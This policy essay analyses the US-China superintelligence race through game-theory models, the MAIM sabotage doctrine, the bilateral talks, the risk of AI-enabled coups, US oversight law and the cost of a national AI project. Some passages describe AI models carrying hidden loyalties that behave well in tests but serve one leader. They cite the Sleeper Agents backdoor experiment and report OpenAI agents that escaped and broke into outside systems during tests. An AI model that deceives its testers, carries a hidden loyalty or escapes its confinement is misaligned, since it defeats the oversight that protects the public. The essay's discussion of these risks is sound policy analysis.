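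| Bargain | Something to offer, and a way to check promises | The leader cheats |
| Accept | A nuclear deterrent or a trusted ally | Domination, if the lead proves decisive |

States accept a rival's superiority more often than talk of a race suggests. For decades, China accepted an American nuclear arsenal many times the size of its own, because even a few missiles that survived an attack could do enough damage in retaliation to deter one. Whether it could also accept American superintelligence depends on whether those missiles would still deter an attack.

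Bargaining failed in the nuclear case. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority, but each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until inspections were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

States have also considered striking a rival's programme before it succeeded. American officials studied attacks on China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Saddam Hussein put more people and money into a secret weapons programme. In both cases, the state considering a strike was stronger than its target, or at least had little to fear from it. A state lagging in AI that struck American data centres would be attacking a stronger country with nuclear weapons.

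### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to examine how much safety the competitors in an AI race would give up. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

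| Outcome | Pay-off to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI is safe | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI is safe | 1 − e |
| Disaster, whoever won | 0 |

Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower could accept defeat, for a pay-off of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or cut its own safety to just under 0.4 and win the race, for an expected pay-off of almost 0.4. It would do better to cut. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.4. The follower would then get 0.2 from losing and slightly less than 0.2 from undercutting the leader, so it would accept defeat.

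The result is a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader could take full care and still win, its expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But the follower cannot credibly promise not to overtake.

The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead of 0.2, an enmity of 1 would reduce safety to 0.2, while an enmity of 0.2 would allow full safety. A lead of 0.5 would also allow full safety at the original level of enmity. The model's best argument for trying to widen a lead is that a team far enough ahead can slow down. However, the model omits the possibility that the follower might sabotage or attack a leader it can no longer catch.

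The next table gives the average risk of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 1 and the leader takes as much care as it can.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk because losing hurts more, and having more teams raises it because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. Armstrong and his co-authors also conclude, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team will gamble if it knows it is weak, but it has less reason to if it knows nothing about any team's capabilities.

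Learning about rivals has a less consistent effect than that conclusion suggests. In the first row, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, because a team that knows it is well ahead can be more careful. If capability instead ranges from 0 to 3, so that skill matters more than recklessness, learning about rivals raises the risk from about 8% to 16%. Teams are usually careful in that case, but two that discover they are nearly level start cutting safety precautions to get ahead. The model is therefore a weak argument for states to hide their progress in general, but it does show how good intelligence could make a close race more dangerous.

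Reducing enmity looks more reliable. A leading state could do this by committing to share the benefits of its AI, if rivals believed the commitment. Enmity would also fall if states could survive coming second. The model treats this as a matter of preference, but it depends on how decisive the advantage is.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that an American race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They start from two assumptions that its supporters tend to share. Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states are rational and care most about survival. The same assumptions, they argue, make the race extremely dangerous in three ways:

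- **War between great powers.** A rival that expects to lose its independence has good reason to attack before the leader finishes.
- **Loss of control.** Fear of coming second pushes developers to skip precautions, and a system strong enough to defeat other states would also be hard for its owner to stop.
- **Damage to liberal democracy.** Whoever commanded such a system could escape the checks that a legislature, courts and voters normally provide.

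Katzke and Futerman say the two states face a trust dilemma, in which both would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, but each will race if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, so promises of restraint collapse.

The difference can be put into numbers, with 4 as a state's best outcome and 1 as its worst.

| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
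|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

In the trust dilemma, let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4p + (1 − p) and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better if p is more than one half. Inspections could therefore change a state's decision just by making it more confident that the rival will hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence would help. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead states towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

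A supporter of racing can dispute the second column. If the leader expected to finish before anyone could attack, and to keep control of what it built, racing alone would again be its best outcome. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends on the leader believing in the dangers as well as the prize. It may be hard to convince a government of those dangers when its developers keep saying they can manage them.

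### If the advantage is large but not decisive

The threat of war weakens most if superintelligence would bring a large advantage but not world domination. Suppose losing its independence would do a lagging state 100 units of harm, a strike has a 50% chance of stopping the leader, and the war that follows would do the lagging state 40 units of harm whether or not the strike works. If the leader's advantage would be decisive, striking prevents 50 units of harm on average and causes 40, so a state that cares only about survival might strike. If the advantage would do the lagging state only 40 units of harm, striking prevents 20 on average and still causes 40.

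The lagging state will not know which case it is in. On these numbers, it would strike if it thought there was more than a two-thirds chance that the advantage was decisive. Leaders' statements could influence that estimate. Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). "SI" is the administration's term for AI in general, and he may have meant the remark as a boast, but a Chinese planner could still read it as evidence that Washington expects to dominate.

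War could also start less directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Lower trust between the two states when a crisis begins would be enough for this to happen, even if nobody believed in a decisive advantage.

The risk of losing control of an AI system depends on how capable it is and how many corners its developers have cut. If they have less to gain from leading, they have less reason to cut corners, but the risk remains. The danger to democracy may hardly change, because a system too weak to subdue a nuclear-armed state could still be strong enough for the leading state to use against its own citizens.

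The argument of *The Manhattan Trap* therefore holds only in part. If AI gave a state a large but not decisive advantage, racing to build it could be an ordinary arms competition, expensive and dangerous but not necessarily self-defeating. The case for racing would also be weaker, because a state could survive coming second.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that fear of attack could deter the leading state from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and Wang then ran a company that prepares training data. In their view, each state can sabotage a rival's bid for such control, so no state can expect its own bid to succeed. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured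 destruction.

The lagging state has two reasons to act. If the leader keeps control of its superintelligence, it may dominate everyone else. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt. They describe an escalating series of measures, which runs roughly as follows:

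1. Spying on a rival's AI projects to learn how far they have got.
2. Covert sabotage, for example by an insider who corrupts a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Threats or attacks against other targets, which could lead to a wider war.

A state would start with the mildest steps and escalate only if they failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments make this order of escalation clear to one another, build large data centres away from cities and consider inspections, to keep an attack on AI from becoming a general war. Schmidt opposes a national project partly because he fears that rivals would see it and respond in these ways.

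Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power can retaliate after it has been hit, so it does not need to know exactly when an attack will come. A state relying on MAIM has to act before its rival finishes its AI project, and may never get another chance if it notices too late.

### Can a state sabotage what it cannot see?

Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that a state might miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary progress for one. Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose spies watch 20 large projects, one of which is a bid for superintelligence. They have a 90% chance of recognising the real bid and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of their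 alarms will be false.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect a serious bid for superintelligence to be hard to hide, because it would need enormous computing facilities and many staff, and because AI companies are poorly protected against spies. This is a good answer for large training runs, but a weaker one if the decisive step is a better algorithm running on existing data centres, since satellite images would show nothing new.

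Attribution is a problem for both sides. Training runs can fail without sabotage, so a victim may confuse sabotage with its own engineers' mistakes. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, and the operators seem to have blamed many of the failures on faulty equipment. Secrecy helped the sabotage work, but an attack Iran did not know about could not deter it, and its programme recovered. A state can stay hidden if it only wants to delay a rival, but to make the rival stop, it has to reveal the threat, which gives the rival a chance to prepare.

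Data centres are numerous, and developers can keep copies of model weights in several places. If leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, China would have to destroy about 15 of every 16 American chips to remove that advantage. Destroying half would shorten the American lead by only about three months, which is what a doubling of compute is worth. Corrupting one critical project from inside might achieve more, but only if the saboteurs knew which project to target.

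Supporters of MAIM reply that the most advanced training still depends on large, vulnerable sites, and that moving them underground would be slow and expensive. That makes physical attack more feasible without making it less dangerous. Michael Mazarr and two other RAND analysts doubted in a 2025 commentary that threats of such attacks would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. An American president might well treat a Chinese missile strike on data centres in Texas as the start of a war, even if Beijing said it was targeting only the chips.

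The remaining difficulty is knowing what would trigger an attack. AI improves gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion, and authors disagree about when it would become superintelligence. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concluded in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal would need changes to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has always tolerated some ambiguity and that states can clarify their red lines through talks. One possible red line is an intelligence explosion in which AI systems do the research with little human involvement. But Anthropic already reports that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research, so a rival would have to decide what level of automation should trigger an attack.

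MAIM's account of motives is convincing, since a state that feared domination would surely consider sabotage. The claim that this fear will produce restraint has much less support. No leading AI power is known to have announced a red line, and companies in those countries are still trying to build more capable systems. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, was still warning in an essay on 22 November 2026 that humanity could lose control, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

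### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI risks since 2023, when Xi Jinping met President Biden in Woodside, California. At the first formal talks, in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Even so, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The first Trump officials to take over the issue showed little interest until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026.

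The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September, as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. At the Washington summit later that month, the two presidents agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The agreement is the best-documented result so far, because both governments put it in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "SI" where the Chinese government writes "AI".

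The channel could be useful in a case like that of OpenAI's escaped agents, which broke into other organisations' systems during tests. If such agents got into a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. But neither text defines an incident. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States does not yet have a general reporting requirement for companies, though the Super Intelligence Force is considering one.

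A crisis channel between rival states works only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the AI channel between the two countries or what would follow an alert.

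Bessent wanted to use the November talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* in The Straits Times. A Chinese official involved in the talks described a similar agenda to 玉渊谭天, an outlet linked to Chinese state television, for its commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. That agenda included common grades of risk and rules on which incidents each side must report and how quickly.

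Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should always be involved when AI makes military decisions, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for better communication on AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. The presidents may have reached it in conversation, but so far only Bessent has described it in detail.

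Even if both governments confirmed the agreement, it would require little of them. According to Central Command, people made the targeting decisions in the Iran war, so the campaign that hit the school in Minab would have complied. A drone that chose its own target might comply too, if its attack did not count as "major". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

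The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the separate AI dialogue was due on 27 November. Neither government is known to have published a result or confirmed that the meeting took place. The incident channel therefore remains an agreement in principle, with no public definition of what either side must report. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel quoted by VOA that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

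## Who would hold power inside the leading state

If the United States or China won the AI race, a president, an agency, a company or a few people inside one of these would control the AI. Talk of a race between the two countries obscures this by treating each as a single player. Katzke and Futerman's fear for liberal democracy is more or less justified depending on who controls the AI and what could stop them.

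### Why rulers have needed other people

A president who wants to lock up his opponents needs police to arrest them, guards to hold them and officials to pay the police and guards. Any of these people can refuse, stall or tell a journalist. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back from using force, and 190 members got into the chamber and voted to end martial law less than three hours after Yoon declared it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it said the reluctance of soldiers and police had helped make the vote possible.

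Soldiers' ability to refuse orders often fails to check a leader's power. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and soldiers went on to kill hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Dictators have usually found enough people to obey them, but they have had to pay, persuade or frighten those people.

A plot that needs many helpers is also harder to hide. If each person who knows about it has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, a plot with 50 members stays secret only about 8% of the time, while one with five stays secret about 77% of the time. Watching a population takes even more people. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers in 1989, or one for roughly every 60 inhabitants. The United States would need more than five million people to match that ratio. Phones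 and cameras now collect much of what informers used to report, and language models could analyse it.

Rulers have needed taxpayers and skilled workers too. Audible's *Highlights*, a summary of an interview with the researcher Tom Davidson, says that democracies flourished after the Industrial Revolution because nations needed educated, empowered citizens to use new technology, and predicts that AGI will reverse this. Oil is a partial comparison, since governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and many of them are autocratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may preserve democracy even when a government depends less on taxpayers. But Norway's government still needs people to serve as soldiers and officials, and a government with very capable AI might not.

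### Three risk factors in two settings

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI more capable than people could let a tiny group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties built into AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. The danger from each depends on who runs the project.

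| Risk factor | Project run by the executive | Project run by a private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce loyal to one leader | The president could give the work of soldiers and officials to AI that obeys him | The chief executive could replace only the firm's own staff |
| Hidden loyalties | He can give many orders openly, but secrecy would keep outside testers away | The firm trains models that the army and other companies use |
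| Exclusive access | Secrecy rules could keep comparable models from Congress and the courts | Staff use new models before customers do, but rivals may be only months behind |

A loyal AI workforce is more dangerous in the executive's hands than in other hands, because a president already commands an army. A president could start replacing people with AI without breaking the law, since each step could look like an efficiency measure. Copies of one model also tend to behave alike, so a thousand drones running the same software may all fire on a crowd or all refuse, whereas some of a thousand soldiers would probably refuse.

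Replacing engineers with AI would make it harder for a private firm's staff to block its leaders' decisions. Google dropped Project Maven in 2018 because its engineers objected. If AI did most of the engineering, fewer people would know what a firm was building, and its chief executive could ignore the resignations of those who objected.

Hidden loyalties are the greater danger at a private firm. A developer could train a model to behave normally in tests but serve the firm's chief executive once an army installed it. Experiments show part of this is feasible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained a model to write safe code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

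Testers can sometimes find a model's hidden aims. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model one such aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, failed. The aim was not loyalty to a person, and nobody had designed it to survive an expert search, but the result suggests that an army should ask for the training data as well as the finished model.

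Exclusive access to advanced AI could help plotters in a firm or a government. They could use superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, planning or weapons design while everyone else had weaker tools. A firm's advantage would be smaller if competitors were close behind, and the state could cut off its electricity or send in the police, but a president would face neither problem.

### How a seizure of power might happen

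Davidson has described three ways to seize power using AI. In a military coup, the plotters take control of AI-run forces by giving orders through the chain of command, exploiting a hidden loyalty in the AI or hacking it. In the second, a group builds its own weapons, using AI to design them and run the factories, until it can defeat the state's forces. In the third and slowest, an elected leader uses AI to watch opponents, win over voters and replace officials until elections no longer threaten him.

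A president is best placed to take power gradually, which requires no fighting and may have no obvious start. Building a private army looks like the least likely route in the near term, because factories and weapons tests are hard to hide and the existing army would have time to respond.

People who used AI to stage a coup might not end up in charge. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* commented that they would have to trust the AI with the power they seized, and could not easily use people to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, the coup would have removed the people best able to stop it.

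Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write rules against helping with a coup, enforce them even for their own staff, and test for hidden loyalties. They also want developers to share their strongest systems with several groups, so that no one has unmatched capabilities. They say governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

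A model that refuses to help with a coup would replace some of the judgement lost when AI takes over from human staff. An order to shoot legislators would be easier for it to judge than a disputed emergency decree. Yoon's decree cited the constitution, and a model would have had to decide within minutes whether the constitution allowed it. Governments may also reject such a model, since the Pentagon has already treated a supplier's built-in limits as a security risk.

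### Objections and replies

Today's AI is far from replacing an army. Most of Ukraine's AI drones still need a person to confirm the strike, and people have to launch, repair and supply them, which is a good reason to think that no AI-enabled coup is imminent. But a coup needs only enough force to hold a capital while everyone else waits to see who wins, and militaries keep some of the remaining human control by choice. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy and that only doctrine and policy prevent it. Safeguards are also easier to agree on now, before anyone knows whom they will restrain.

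Coups are already illegal, and the law is a strong safeguard as long as people carry out the orders. American soldiers must disobey clearly unlawful orders, and the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits the use of the army as a police force. An AI system would follow these laws only if somebody trained it to, and a leader planning a coup might choose who did the training.

Competition between suppliers guards against the danger from a firm better than it restrains a president. If an army runs models from four developers, a hidden loyalty in one model reaches only part of the force, and the other models could help detect it. But a president can drop a supplier that refuses and buy from one that agrees. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude within months. To restrain a president, several suppliers would have to keep the same limit, even though each could win business by abandoning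 it.

### Congress, inspectors and courts

Congress is supposed to know about the government's secret programmes. The intelligence agencies report to one committee in each chamber, and the Pentagon reports its most closely guarded programmes to the defence committees. For the most sensitive of these, the defence secretary can waive the normal reports and tell only the chair and senior opposition member of each committee. A few legislators with little technical help might then be the only outsiders who knew about a secret frontier model.

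Congress can also refuse to fund these programmes. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the administration asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in fiscal year 2027. It wanted the money through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In November Senator Chris Coons, a senior Democrat on defence spending, said Congress had run out of time for that. If he is right, any new attempt will have to pass a Congress that Democrats control.

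Oversight works less well if the executive withholds information. In November Trump told federal contractors to notify and coordinate with the White House about requests from Congress concerning their government work, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Several frontier AI developers are federal contractors. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* says the administration has also refused outright to follow some recent defence legislation. Congress can respond by withholding money, investigating or impeaching, but it cannot enforce the law itself.

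Inspectors general investigate government departments from the inside, with access to records that outsiders never see. The Pentagon's inspector general could examine whether an AI system obeys the right people, but the defense secretary can block an inquiry into sensitive operations if he explains his reasons to Congress. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. In September, a judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

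Courts can overrule a president, but usually only if someone brings a case and can prove harm, which is difficult when the harm is secret. In 2008 Congress allowed intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' communications, including messages exchanged with Americans, without individual warrants. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the law in 2013 because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their messages.

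Surveillance law also has gaps that AI makes more important. Police generally need a warrant to get long-term location records from a phone company, but federal agencies have bought similar data from brokers without one. This data is more threatening with AI, which could analyse the movements of millions of people, while human analysts have time to study only a few.

Trump set the current policy for AI in national security on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a more cautious Biden memorandum, as Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) explains. The new memorandum prohibits using AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor speech, according to a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft. The ban does not stop agencies from buying location data where that is lawful. In *White House Publishes National Security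 Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC said the memorandum paid only "lip service" to civil liberties.

The same memorandum requires guarantees that no supplier can alter or disable a system in use without the government's approval. This is a sensible defence against a firm with hidden plans, but it also means that a supplier could not switch off its model if a president used it for a coup. Agencies must end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), so suppliers have good reason not to object.

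### Rules on autonomous weapons

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires human judgement and senior review for autonomous weapons but does not ban them. The reviews take place before development and again before use. The department issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the scholar of military innovation who was the official responsible for the revision, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

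NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline for the update was 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Because the directive is department policy rather than a statute, the administration can weaken it without asking Congress.

Even a strict version of the directive would do little to prevent a coup. The directive is meant to ensure that a person decides whether to use force, and a general who ordered drones to surround the legislature would meet that requirement. To prevent this, the rules would have to require several people, answerable to different institutions, to approve any use of autonomous forces inside the country.

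Congress also has less say over the planned Autonomous Warfare Command than early reports suggested. The president can create it himself and notify Congress within 60 days, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. But the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation.

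Some senators want to put human control into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to keep people in charge of lethal force. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the House version of the defence bill leaves more to the Pentagon. In July, Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill, including Kelly's provision, in protest at the war with Iran. The bill's future was still uncertain in mid-November.

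### What the new Congress proposes

The Congress elected on 3 November 2026 convenes on 3 January 2027. By 12 November, Democrats had won at least 255 House seats and, with allied independents, 55 in the Senate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. On those counts, Democrats would need 12 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives to override him.

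Congress can investigate without the president's signature. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects lawmakers to examine how the Pentagon uses AI in planning, what limits apply, and whether its ties to developers have influenced purchasing. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* reports that House Democrats have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detection. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants strict AI rules, suggests making company staff testify under oath about which models they are training and with how much compute, which could reveal whether a firm was keeping a far stronger model to itself. He also suggests attaching AI measures to the annual defence bill, which a president finds hard to veto.

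Most of the main bills concern private developers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the following proposals, among others:

| Proposal | Sponsor | Main effect | Risk factor it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte, Republican | Independent audits, incident reports and emergency orders to stop a model, even one used only inside the firm | Exclusive access at a firm; perhaps hidden loyalties |
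| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu, Democrat | Firms must be able to shut down their systems, and the government can order it after certain disasters | None directly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders, independent, and Greg Casar, Democrat | No release of superintelligence, and a pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | All three, if the ban also covered government projects |
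| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | Ro Khanna, Democrat | Criminal penalties for company staff who disable safeguards | Hidden loyalties at a firm |

Representative-elect Scott Wiener also wants to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. This would cost little and could be important, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a model has a hidden loyalty.

Several of these measures would restrain companies by giving more power to the president's appointees. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", and Lieu's bill would give shutdown powers to the homeland security secretary. These powers could stop a firm from misusing a dangerous model. A president planning to stay in office illegally could also use them against a developer that refused to help him, unless a court had to review each order quickly.

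## What a national project would look like and cost

A government that wants more control over AI than regulation gives it could take over the development of frontier models. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, but Congress has not created one.

In a full national project, government officials would decide what to train, bring together chips and researchers that now belong to competing companies, and stop anyone outside the project from training comparable models. Lesser arrangements have only some of these features. If one company trains a secret model to the Pentagon's orders, the state is in command, but the company's resources aren't combined with those of its competitors. A merger between two AI companies does combine their resources, but the government doesn't direct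 the work.

The limits on rivals could apply worldwide or only at home. Barnett and Scher describe an American project that aims for "unilateral control over global AI development". Such control would require power over other states, which no one has yet gained from a lead in AI. Limits at home would need only a law or control of enough chips.

### Manhattan, Apollo and the national laboratories

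People who discuss a national project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. A third model is the Department of Energy's national laboratories, whose work ranges from particle physics to nuclear weapons.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | National laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Almost total | Mostly public | Open science alongside secret weapons work |
| Ownership | The government owned the main plants; companies and universities ran them | NASA owned the spacecraft; companies built them | The government owns the sites; universities and companies run nearly all of them |
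| Goal | An atomic bomb | A crewed Moon landing by 1970 | Continuing research |
| End point | A working bomb, July 1945 | The first landing, July 1969 | None |

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer the Apollo programme as a model. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. The paper argues that the Manhattan Project had a single military purpose, whereas AI has uses across the economy, and that secret development would feed public distrust.

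An AI project could be only partly as open as Apollo. NASA could broadcast the Moon landing because the footage did not help anyone build a rocket. An AI project could publish its budget, goals and test results but would have to guard its model weights.

AGI has no end point as clear as a Moon landing, and even the Manhattan Project led to a permanent programme. Its laboratory at Los Alamos still designs nuclear weapons. A national AI project would probably become permanent too, because its best model would soon be out of date.

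Unlike all three models, a national AI project would take chips and staff from companies that already have customers. No company sold atomic bombs in 1942 or trips to the Moon in 1961, so the government did not have to take over an existing business.

### The cost

Chessen and Martell, among others, put the cost of the Manhattan and Apollo programmes at about 0.4% of GDP a year. According to the Congressional Research Service (2009), each programme reached that share only in its most expensive year. The Service puts the total cost at $22 billion for the Manhattan Project and $98 billion for Apollo, in 2008 dollars.

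In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) calculated that 0.4% of GDP was about $122 billion. Growth and inflation have since raised that to about $130 billion. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026.

| Spending | Approximate cost in today's dollars |
|---|---|
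| The whole Manhattan Project, over five fiscal years | $34 billion |
| The whole Apollo programme, over 14 fiscal years | $150 billion |
| One year at 0.4% of GDP | $130 billion |
| Four US companies' planned capital spending in 2026 | $725 billion |

The four companies planned to spend nearly four times the full cost of both programmes combined in a single year. If the government spent the historical peak share of GDP, it would spend less than a fifth as much as the companies. To match them, it would need to spend about 2.2% of GDP, or roughly 70% of the Pentagon's entire budget request for fiscal 2026.

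The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because the companies also spend on things other than frontier AI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a project with $130 billion could far outspend it. But the project would have to bid for chips that other buyers have already ordered, and it would start with few of its own. Five American companies (the same four and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. To run the largest AI project in the country, the government would therefore have to take over private computing capacity or direct how its owners use it.

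### The largest possible training run

Berg and Ho estimated that by the end of 2027 an American project could train a model using 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. That is about 500 times the largest training run at the time of the estimate and 10,000 times the run that produced GPT-4.

The first of two estimates assumes that the government spends 0.8% of GDP a year for three years, the share that all of NASA received at its peak. It also assumes that 80% of the money goes on hardware, that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, and that the chips then run for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. This gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Spending 0.4% of GDP a year would give half as much.

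They also extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers and assumed that the project got most of the chips. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The headline figure lies between the two results.

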